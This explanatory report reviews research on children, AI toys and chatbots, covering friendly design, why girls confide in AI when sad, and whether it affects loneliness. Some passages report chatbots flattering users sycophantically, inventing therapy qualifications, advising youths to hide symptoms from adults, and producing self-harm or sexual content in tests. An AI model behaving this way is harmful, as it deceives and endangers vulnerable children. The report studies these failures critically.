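AI toys combine nearly all these features with a soft body. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11, three of them girls, play with toys from the company Curio in October 2025. The toys were Grem, Gabbo and Grok (a plush rocket, not the chatbot). All three used the same conversational AI, built on large language models, but each had a different personality.

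The children first asked the toys' names, birthdays and favourite colours, much as they would with a new classmate. When one toy gave seven as its favourite number, three children squealed and a girl called Ivy (the researchers changed all the names) hugged the toy. She was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to have one "so it can talk to us whenever they want."

The toys seemed friendly, but they soon frustrated some children by not responding properly to their requests. When children asked Grem for a story, it stayed silent or replied, "What would you like to do today?" A girl who had asked several times concluded that "this thing does not work." To switch a toy off, children had to say "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed" and several other versions, but the toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times."

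Two boys compared the toys with Alexa, which they said "interrupts less" and "responds faster". When a researcher asked what they would think of Alexa inside a stuffed toy, one said it would be fine. The toys' cuddly bodies and affectionate words did not make up for their bad turn-taking. Another boy found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12."

The toys also stayed cheerful whatever the children did. When two boys teased one by asking if it had chocolate on its face, it answered, "my favorite candy is you." Children called the toys ugly and dumb, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. The toys replied warmly and often apologised, and the teasing got worse. Dangol and colleagues worry that children miss a lesson they would learn from a real playmate, who would object or walk away. But the children may equally have been testing a gadget. One boy clearly was, and he cheered when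 he found a maths question it couldn't answer.

In a drawing exercise, the children finished comic strips about things that might go wrong. One strip showed a toy repeating a child's secret in front of her family. A boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. Ivy wanted it to apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and never telling it a secret again. Both judged the toy by the standards they would apply to a friend.

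The sessions show that features meant to create a friend can raise expectations that the product then fails to meet. But the study involved only eight children, who already knew the researchers and played with one company's toys for less than an hour at a time, so it can't show how common such reactions are. Two sessions are also too few to show whether a child who curses a toy in the first week will be attached to it by the tenth.

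### "I care" against "AI doesn't experience feelings"

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested experimentally whether a friendly style changes what children think of a chatbot. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, half of them boys, each with a parent. All of them read two short conversations, in random order, between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group.

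The friend-like chatbot said, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." It said it was proud of the student and promised to support the student. The machine-like version never used the word "I". It said that "AI doesn't experience feelings" but knows that being ignored can upset people, and it referred to research and to what many students feel. The researchers used the same language model, GPT-4.5, to write both conversations, which were almost the same length. The table gives the adolescents' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

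| Rating | Friend-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Friendly wording raised all five averages, with the biggest effect on closeness. The machine-like chatbot still scored above the midpoint for seeming human, even though it denied having feelings. Part of that score reflects how clearly it communicated, one of the five items in the human-likeness scale.

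Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in their analysis, which adjusted for background characteristics such as age. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they count as real. The adjustment can change the result a good deal, and in a plain comparison of the published averages, the helpfulness gap would be more than three times its standard error. The adolescents probably found the friend-like chatbot more helpful, although its advice was much the same.

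Among adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots, 67% preferred the friend-like one, 14% preferred the machine-like one, and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents did not want to chat with either. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, but 53% still picked the friend-like version and 29% the machine-like one. Many parents apparently want a chatbot to be nice to their children, whatever they think of AI friendship in general.

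The experiment also partly tests the idea that children treat devices as friends because they want company. Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress than those who preferred the machine-like one, and their parents described weaker family relationships (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average). These differences fit the idea, but feelings of isolation, the closest measure to loneliness, did not clearly differ between any two groups. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the machine-like chatbot. The findings are also correlations, so something else might explain the preference.

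Boys rated the friend-like chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five measures. Friendly design therefore doesn't seem to appeal more to girls than to boys, at least from age 11.

The two conversations differed in several ways, including the use of "I", the praise, the promises and the reminders about being AI, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A chatbot that calls itself "AI" and cites research when a 12-year-old has had a bad day may also put her off by sounding stiff. Reading someone else's conversation for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having one's own. But Kim and colleagues cite a longer study, in which a week with a friend-like chatbot led to a stronger bond than a week with a plainer one.

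### Keeping a child interested and winning her trust

A serious argument for friendly design is that it can keep children learning. A child who gives up after two wrong answers learns little from even the best maths program. The 2026 review describes chatbots that encouraged children who had gone silent, adjusted questions to the child's level and helped with reading, science and storytelling. One took the role of Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision, to help children practise empathy, which a database of facts about eyesight could hardly have done.

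The objection is that the friend-like chatbot in the experiment earned more trust although it was no more reliable. A girl who trusts a chatbot because it says it cares has learned nothing about whether its answers are correct or who can read what she tells it. Google seems aware of the problem. In its 2025 email about Gemini, which 9to5Google quoted, it asked parents to remind their children that the software "can't think for itself or feel emotions", even though it sometimes talks like a human. This leaves parents to correct an impression that the product creates by the way it talks.

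The review argues that the benefits and risks are inseparable because the same features produce both. That seems too strong. A chatbot can ask a good follow-up question, wait patiently and praise a correct answer without promising to always be there for the child. That promise adds closeness but doesn't help the child learn. Keeping a child engaged is not always a benefit either, as in the case of the boy who couldn't get his toy to go to bed.

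Separating the two is harder when the lesson depends on a character, as it does with Noel. Companies also have a commercial reason not to try, since nearly five times as many adolescents preferred the friend-like chatbot as preferred the machine-like one. But the adolescents chose between a chatbot that claimed to care and one that avoided the word "I". Kim and colleagues did not offer a warm, funny chatbot that was open about being a machine, which many might have liked just as well.

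## Why do girls ask AI for help when they are sad, and what does it answer?

Girl Scouts of the USA has published little about why girls ask AI for help when they feel sad. Its closest results are that 43% of girls would turn to AI if a parent seemed too busy, and 27% prefer AI for things they don't want to discuss with a parent. Its earlier surveys give some background, but most direct evidence on the reasons comes from teenagers and young adults.

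### Busy parents

In June 2025, nine months before the AI survey, Wakefield Research asked 1,000 girls aged 5 to 13 about screens at home. Girl Scouts of the USA (2025) reported that 52% felt overlooked because their parents were on their own devices. Even alongside the 43%, this finding does not establish that girls talk to AI because their parents are busy with devices.

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. They come from different groups of girls, and because they add up to only 95%, there could be no overlap even if they came from the same group. The 43% also concerns a parent who seems too busy to *answer*, and many of the girls may have been thinking of a spelling or maths problem.

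The ages don't fit this explanation well either. Parents' phones seem to bother girls most at 8 to 10, when 64% had trouble getting a parent's attention. The share at 11 to 13 was about 48%, an estimate from the organisation's figures that assumes the three age groups were equal in size. But the oldest girls are the most likely to ask AI for comfort, if age makes any difference.

The 2025 survey also suggests that some girls ask AI for help because they are already using a device when they start to feel sad. More than half the girls (56%) said they went online to fight boredom, and a girl who already has a tablet in her hands doesn't need much of a reason to type something into it.

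### Loneliness

The organisation's 2024 survey of another 1,000 girls found that most felt lonely, especially the oldest. Girl Scouts of the USA (2024) also reported that confidence fell with age, with 86% of girls aged 5 to 7 believing they could tackle challenges, compared with 73% of those aged 11 to 13. But almost every child is lonely sometimes, and the published results don't distinguish a girl who felt left out at one birthday party from one who eats alone every day. They also don't connect loneliness with AI.

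Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey found that young AI users who felt lonely were more likely to confide in AI. Among users aged 9 to 17, 45% of those who felt lonely often or some of the time had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. There was a similar gap between those who found it very or pretty hard to make friends (48%) and those who didn't find it hard at all (31%).

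Lonely children are more likely to confide in AI. Since the overall rate of confiding was 37%, lonely children must have made up about 43% of the AI users and about half of those who had confided, while the other half hardly ever felt lonely.

Loneliness makes a bigger difference to whether a child would go to AI *first*. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% would choose an AI chatbot first to discuss their feelings, compared with 7% of those who sometimes felt lonely and 3% of the rest. Likewise, 16% of the least happy children would choose a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest.

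### Secrecy, judgement and the time of night

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor (some had told both a friend and an adult).

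This doesn't prove that they chose a chatbot *because* it was private, since people look up many things without telling anyone. An earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), suggested that low cost, immediacy and "perceived privacy" explain the appeal, but this was the researchers' interpretation, not something users told them.

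Chatbots may be less private than they seem, because a company may keep what a girl types. Many children seem to know this. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of those aged 9 to 17 recognised that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI, although only 24% were sure. Those who confide anyway may mind a company knowing their secrets less than they would mind their mother knowing.

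A chatbot also doesn't laugh at anyone or repeat a secret at school. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* quotes a teenager who felt that people judge and AI doesn't. Surgo Health, a health research organisation, found that some young people thought AI was easier to talk to than people and didn't want to burden anyone. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on secrecy, but the two reasons are hard to separate because people often keep things secret for fear of being judged.

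Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, told Chatterjee he was so frightened of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" A chatbot will keep answering that question after a friend might have lost patience, even at one in the morning, and nobody at school will hear about it. It is less clear whether a frightened boy should get the same reassurance that many times.

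### Having nobody to tell

The best evidence for Keating's claim that girls feel "they have no other option" comes from a national survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, most of them older than the Girl Scouts' respondents. MacPhee and Sgaier describe the survey in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*. MacPhee runs the Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, and Sgaier runs Surgo Health.

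Of those who had used generative AI for their mental health, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people were also two to three times as likely to have used it if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help. MacPhee and Sgaier conclude that young people turn to AI because "other options feel unattainable", not because it works well.

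That 65% comes from a small and troubled group. About 12% of the respondents, or roughly 156 people, had used AI this way, so chance could move the 65% by about eight points either way. The group may be even smaller, because MacPhee and Sgaier give the 12% as a share of all the young people, while Surgo Health's own announcement and Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) give it as a share of those who reported mental health struggles. This group has little in common with a 10-year-old who asks Alexa to cheer her up after losing a football match.

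Some young people who already have help also ask AI. In the 2026 survey by McBain and colleagues, 28% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had also asked a chatbot for advice. The published percentages imply a rate of about 17% for everyone else. Young people with more to talk about probably seek help from more sources, including chatbots.

For most children, AI seems to be an extra place to ask for help. More than half of those in Common Sense Media's survey would first talk to a trusted adult about their feelings. But about a third of the AI users MacPhee and Sgaier describe had no other source of support.

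### How many young people do this?

Surveys give answers ranging from about one in eight to nearly three in five. Much of the range comes from what each one counted.

The largest figure comes from the least representative sample. The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026, but all of them attended schools enrolled in the foundation's own programmes, which may have signed up because they were worried about their students. Hopelab reports two smaller figures for American teenagers, one from Pew Research Center and one from a national survey by the Rithm Project. The table lists the results in order.

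| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, cited by Hopelab | US teenagers | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Have sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13% |
| Rithm Project, cited by Hopelab | US teenagers | Use AI for personal and relational support | 18% |
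| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, such as when sad or stressed | 19% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | Children aged 9–12 | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 23% (29% of AI users) |
| Girl Scouts of the USA, March 2026 | Girls aged 11–13 | Have asked AI for help when sad, anxious or lonely | 51% |
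| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Over 5,500 students | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

The Jed Foundation's wording is the broadest, and would count a boy who made silly pictures with an image generator on a bad day as having used AI when he was sad. Nearly a third of the students used AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, and just over a tenth talked to it for companionship. So most of those who use AI when they feel low are not looking for company, which is another reason to doubt that girls who ask AI for help want companionship.

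The Jed Foundation's figures differ slightly between reports. In its preliminary results in July, four in five students used AI and nearly three in five used it when feeling low. Its *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) gives the second figure as "more than half". Chatterjee reported in the same week that 90% had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in difficult moments.

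#### Is the Girl Scouts' 51% too high?

In November 2025, McBain and colleagues asked a question similar to the Girl Scouts' one. Their youngest group, aged 12 to 14, was close in age to the oldest girls in the Girl Scouts survey. Only 23 of the 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 (10%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

Girls probably did so more than boys, since the rate across all ages in that survey was 25% for females and about 14% for males. If the ratio was the same at ages 12 to 14, about 13% of girls that age did so. If only two-thirds of those girls had ever used a chatbot, the rate among users would be about 20%, still well under half of the Girl Scouts' 51%.

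Four months of growth can't explain that gap. Part of it may come from the words "mental health", which could make a 12-year-old think of an illness, although McBain and colleagues explained that they meant times when she felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Voice assistants may account for more of it. McBain and colleagues asked only about chatbots, while a girl answering the Girl Scouts' question could have counted asking a speaker to play something happy. The Girl Scouts' figure would also be higher if the girls in their sample were unusually keen technology users.

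#### More people, but not more regulars

McBain and colleagues found that the share who had asked AI for such advice rose from 13% to 19% between their two surveys. The 2026 paper describes this as growth over a year, but the surveys were only about nine months apart. The second questionnaire also added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which would bring in people who had asked for advice about everyday stress, such as exams.

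The share of respondents who sought advice from AI at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among users, it fell from 65.5% to 42.8% as the number of occasional users grew. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern. Of AI users aged 9 to 17, 37% had discussed their feelings with AI, but only 13% did so every week.

#### Girls and boys

The 2026 paper found that girls and young women ask AI for advice about distress more often than boys and young men do, which is a new result. McBain and colleagues found no clear difference between the sexes in their first survey, and neither Common Sense Media nor the Digital Wellness Lab found girls more likely to confide in AI. McBain and colleagues suggest that girls and young women may ask more often because more of them have conditions such as anxiety.

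#### Children under 12

Very little of this evidence covers the Girl Scouts' younger respondents. Common Sense Media's survey started at age 9, McBain and colleagues' at 12, and MacPhee and Sgaier's at 13. Of these surveys, only the Girl Scouts' includes girls aged 5 to 8, so the others in the table can't be used to check its figures for that age group.

The surveys differ on whether younger children are less likely to turn to AI for emotional support. McBain and colleagues found the lowest rate in their youngest group, and Common Sense Media found that confiding rises with age. But in the Jed Foundation's schools, middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, even though they used AI less overall.

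### Do they find the advice helpful?

In the first survey by McBain and colleagues, 93% of users found AI's support helpful, as did 92% in the second. MacPhee and Sgaier's findings seem to conflict with this. Half of the users in their survey felt neutral or negative about the support they got, and one in three wished they had not used AI for it.

The two results are more similar than they look. The 2026 survey let users call the advice very helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and only 25% chose "very", while 67% chose "somewhat". Because there was no neutral option, anyone who felt slightly better would probably have chosen "somewhat helpful". One young man in the survey MacPhee and Sgaier describe said he felt "a little better", but that "it felt like putting a band-aid on a giant gash". He could truthfully have answered "somewhat helpful" in the 2026 survey and "neutral" in the other.

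His group was also more troubled to begin with. A chatbot may be good at calming someone before a spelling test but of little use to someone with depression.

Advice can feel helpful without being good, and McBain and colleagues warn that the high ratings may partly reflect flattery. Some of the young people in the other survey said they knew AI was telling them what they wanted to hear. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do, compared with 3% of other AI users. Feeling understood may be why they confide in AI, or it may result from many agreeable replies. The effect on them over months may also differ from how it feels on the day.

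### What do chatbots answer?

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so this training can make a model too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model might praise a weak homework essay. If a girl has quarrelled with her best friend, it might agree that the friend is horrible after hearing only one side.

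MacPhee and Sgaier argue that AI systems have commercial incentives to keep users engaged when they should connect them with people who can help. They also give examples of chatbots inventing therapy qualifications and advising young people on hiding symptoms from adults.

#### Tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, tested ChatGPT with 1,200 prompts, and more than half produced harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. Some replies encouraged self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, the first within minutes.

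The test shows that ChatGPT's safeguards failed often on the subjects where a child most needs them. That doesn't mean half of all sad girls who write to ChatGPT get a dangerous answer, because the share depends on what the testers typed. Researchers who look for weak points choose subjects where a failure would matter most, while most messages from 12-year-olds are about everyday school matters. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so today's share could be quite different.

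Common Sense Media tested AI companions in 2025 and found that their age limits didn't work, and that they could give dangerous advice and produce sexual material, according to CBS News. The tests don't show how often companions do this, but users' experiences give some idea. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that about one in three teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

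Ordinary chatbots did better on a stricter question in the March 2026 survey. Among users aged 9 to 12, 16% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for their age. Of all the children who had this experience, only a third told a trusted adult the last time it happened. Neither survey linked these experiences to conversations about sadness.

A young girl may also get replies meant for someone older. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, but a 12-year-old can get an account by entering a false birth date. Any protection that depends on her stated age then fails.

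#### Do they send children to people?

Common Sense Media asked children who had discussed their feelings with AI whether a chatbot had ever told them where to get mental health support. Thirty-nine percent said yes and 61% said no.

The 61% who received no information about support should not all be counted as failures, since a girl who is cross with her brother doesn't need a helpline number. A better sign is whether the children who need support are the ones who hear about it. Among those who felt lonely often or some of the time, 48% had received such information. Since lonely children made up about half of those who had confided, the figure for the others must be about 29%.

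Chatbots may therefore be detecting some signs of distress. But lonely children may just talk to them more often, and so have more chances to see a standard notice. Either way, half of the lonely children who had confided in AI could not remember it telling them where to find help. The figures also group newer models with older ones, and chatbots that carefully suggest talking to an aunt with those that paste in a phone number.

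### An invented example: nobody to sit with

In this invented example, a 12-year-old tells a device that she has no one to sit with at lunch. The replies that follow, also invented, show how differently software could respond to the same message.

A scripted assistant might say, "I'm sorry you're feeling down. Would you like to hear a joke?" This does little harm or good, and the conversation soon ends. The Spark & Stitch Institute recalls Dr. Sbaitso, an early program that answered nearly everything with "Why do you feel that way?" until its users got bored and stopped.

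An agreeable chatbot might reply, "That's so unfair, and those girls don't deserve you. You can always talk to me at lunch!" This is much more comforting, and at 12 it might be exactly what she wants to hear. But the chatbot has no information about those girls, who may not have noticed she was alone. If she spends lunch talking to it on her phone, she will look as if she doesn't want company.

A chatbot that steers a girl towards other people might say, "That sounds lonely. Is there anyone in your classes you like talking to, even a little?" If she mentions a girl from art class, it could suggest asking that classmate before lunch if they can sit together, and help her work out what to say. It could then ask which grown-up she would find easiest to tell.

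Asking one girl beforehand is easier than walking up to a full table. In the Girl Scouts' 2024 survey, 52% of girls said having a friend beside them would encourage them to talk to a new kid, but this girl doesn't have a friend beside her.

A chatbot can be warm and still steer a sad girl towards other people. The friend-like chatbot in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang also encouraged the upset student to talk to classmates.

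It is harder to help a girl who came to the chatbot because she didn't want to tell her mother, or because her mother didn't listen last time. Telling her to "talk to a trusted adult" is useless, and it may teach her not to bring the subject up again. The chatbot would have to ask who else she could talk to, such as a school counsellor, a grandmother or a friend's older sister, and keep talking to her while she thinks about it.

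## Does confiding in AI help or harm children?

Lonely young people confide in AI more than others do, and there are three rival explanations. AI may replace human friends, so that children who rely on it see less of other people and become lonelier. It may add to their friendships by giving them another place to take a problem. Or it may have little effect, and lonely children may just use it more.

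A one-off survey can't show whether AI replaces children's friends or lonely children simply use it more. A 12-year-old who has few friends and talks to a chatbot every evening may have neglected her friends for the chatbot, or found it after they dropped her. Researchers who question the same children several times can see which came first. If AI replaces friends, children who start using it should later spend less time with other people than similar children who don't. If lonely children simply use it more, the loneliness should come first, and using AI should not change it afterwards.

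Even when chatbot use comes before a change in a child's wellbeing, something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who uses a chatbot. The groups then start out similar, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from what they did in the trial.

More than one explanation may be right. A lonely girl might turn to a chatbot and become lonelier from using it, while another girl might use the same chatbot to plan what to say to a friend.

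### Gallup's survey of young people

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab published a survey on friendship, loneliness and AI in November 2026. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion. Far more had used it to look up information (82%) or asked it for advice (68%). About 93% had a close friend they saw in person.

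Most companion users therefore can't have swapped all their human friends for AI. If 93 in every 100 young people have a close in-person friend, only 7 don't. Even if all 7 used AI as a companion, 26 of the 33 companion users, or about four in five, would have such a friend. The calculation is rough because 93% is the middle value of the 16 countries' figures. A girl who keeps her best friend may still see her less often.

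Young people who used AI for companionship were lonelier than other young people. The researchers caution that their survey can't establish if loneliness leads young people to AI, if using AI changes their social lives, or if other circumstances account for the link. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship, which fits all three explanations.

Life at home is one of those other circumstances. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that young people with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a parent or other caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite situation. A girl who doesn't feel safe at home may well be lonelier than her classmates and have more reason to confide in a chatbot, even if the chatbot has no effect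 on her.

Gault reports that in most countries, users of AI companions were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or a low one. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, but only 12% of Polish users did. By comparison, the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026) reports that 41% of all the young people surveyed called their in-person friendship highly supportive and close. The researchers advise caution with such comparisons, because people may expect less from a chatbot than from a friend.

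Young people's high ratings of AI's advice may not mean that it improves their lives, since something can feel helpful at the time without going with a better life. Young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people. Yet scrolling through short videos was the only online activity the researchers measured that was associated with lower ratings of life.

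Gallup drew random samples in only two countries and relied on online volunteers in the other 14, which weakens the sample. The Pinterest Impact Fund, which belongs to a social media company, supported the work. The 33% figure may also be too high for Americans, because young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI less than those elsewhere.

### Three trials

Three recent trials randomly assigned how people used a chatbot. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one conducted there. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) covers another with Replika, a popular companion app. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the third, which tested ChatGPT for a joint project of OpenAI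 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None of the trials enrolled schoolchildren or tested a therapy product.

| Trial | People | Length | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks | A supportive AI "friend" designed for the trial | Texting a fellow student picked at random, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
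| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | 3 weeks | Replika, a companion app | Playing word games | No overall effect on social health or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | ChatGPT, a general chatbot | Using it by text or voice, for personal or other subjects | No significant effect on loneliness, time with people, dependence or problematic use |

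Canadian students who texted each other became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who talked to an AI friend did no better than those who wrote in a journal. The researchers had built the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend and expected it to work about as well as texting a stranger.

Other findings are more encouraging. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as another person did. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* suggests that the mixed findings may be compatible because the relief could be temporary. Brief chats with AI have brought immediate benefits, but it was unclear whether daily chats would make people less lonely over time.

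The comparison with the journal matters as much as the one with the student. For a girl who would otherwise have phoned a friend, the chatbot looks like a poor substitute. But in McBain and colleagues' 2026 survey, most of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. Their alternative was closer to a journal than to a friend, and the chatbot did no worse than the journal in this trial.

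The student who texts back can also become an acquaintance to sit next to in a lecture. That may explain part of the 9%, and a chatbot could not provide this benefit even if its replies were better.

In the Replika trial, people spent at least ten minutes a day with the app or the games. The Replika users who most wanted company saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a larger effect on their dealings with people. This perception was not randomly assigned, so the link may reflect users' personalities. But if the link is real, the app could affect users who strongly see it as human even if its average effect is zero. Young children tend to see machines this way more than adults do.

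Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

The trial by Fang and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, deals most directly with confiding. They told some people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT and others to discuss impersonal ones. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. Personal conversations made no detectable difference to how lonely people felt or how dependent on the chatbot they became. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it.

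Trials of this size would miss small effects. If the three Canadian groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. In a simple comparison of two such groups, a difference has to be at least about 0.28 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's score from the average). The trials are therefore evidence against a large effect within a few weeks, but they don't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over a school year.

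### Following people for a year

Two longer studies followed adults for about 12 months without telling them how to use AI. They suggest that loneliness may increase chatbot use and that chatbot use may increase loneliness, though the evidence for both effects is weak.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier afterwards. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

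The second result deserves more weight because it comes from a better measure, and it supports the idea that lonely people simply use AI more. The first result may still be real, since feeling isolated differs from lacking connections. But trying two measures also gives researchers two chances of a lucky result. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

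*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. The researchers first surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for company, and how much they confided in them.

Those who confided more at the start tended to confide more a year later, and that continued confiding was associated with slightly lower well-being. This indirect effect was 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale like IQ, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a person who confided one standard deviation more than average at the start would score about a third of a point lower. Adding the direct link between early confiding and later well-being, which could be due to chance, brings the difference to just under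 one point.

Heavy chatbot use seemed to lead to more confiding, since people who used chatbots heavily at the start confided more by the end. Confiding did not lead people to use chatbots more intensively a year later. About a quarter of the participants who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots altogether.

#### Did chatbots take time from people?

This study also tests most directly whether chatbots replace human contact, because its second survey asked how much time people spent with others in person. Those who confided more in chatbots spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss of human contact mainly explains why confiding is linked to lower well-being.

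Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The link between confiding and well-being at the second survey was about −0.07 standard deviations. Time with people accounted for −0.02 of this, or roughly 30%, leaving −0.05. The remainder was no longer statistically significant, but that does not mean time with people explained it. The proportions were similar for intensive use and for companionship.

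The researchers also measured time with people only once, at the end. Someone could have turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away, and the figures would look the same as if the chatbot had replaced those friends. To show that chatbots replaced time with people, the researchers would need to find that this time fell *after* chatbot use rose.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. The most intensive chatbot users and the participants with the highest well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they knew about the missing participants.

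The trials don't contradict the study. The largest effect the study found through continued use was 0.03 standard deviations. A trial with two equal groups would need about 17,000 people to distinguish a difference that small from chance, so no trial with a few hundred participants could have found it.

#### Which users are lonely?

One-off surveys of adult users fit the idea that lonely people are drawn to AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which 90% of students who used an AI companion were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The number of people in a user's life, a tendency to worry and signs of problematic use did predict it.

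*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of Character.AI users, found no sign that chatbot companionship mattered most to people with few friends, which would be expected if it made up for missing ones. People with small social networks had lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots for company. Heavy use in general went with *higher* well-being, but heavy use for companionship went with lower well-being. So a parent who only tracks how long a child spends with a chatbot may miss important differences in how the child uses it.

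### Evidence on teenagers

There is much less research on under-18s, and it mostly describes which teenagers use AI and what they say about it. In 2026, the Jed Foundation reported a link between teenagers' AI use and suicidal thoughts. Chatterjee likewise wrote that how young people use chatbots is linked to their mental health. Troubled teenagers have more reason to look for help, so a link like this would appear even if chatbots helped most of those who asked.

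In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the anxious adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had read only a sample conversation, so the chatbot can't have caused their anxiety.

Researchers who worked on the Rithm Project's survey told KRDO, an American news outlet, that risky use of AI seems to come less from isolation than from "feeling like a burden" to others. One 24-year-old man went back to AI because he had noticed that people "got tired of me complaining about the same thing". A girl with plenty of friends could feel the same after telling them about her parents' divorce for the fifth time, and counting her friends would not identify her as at risk.

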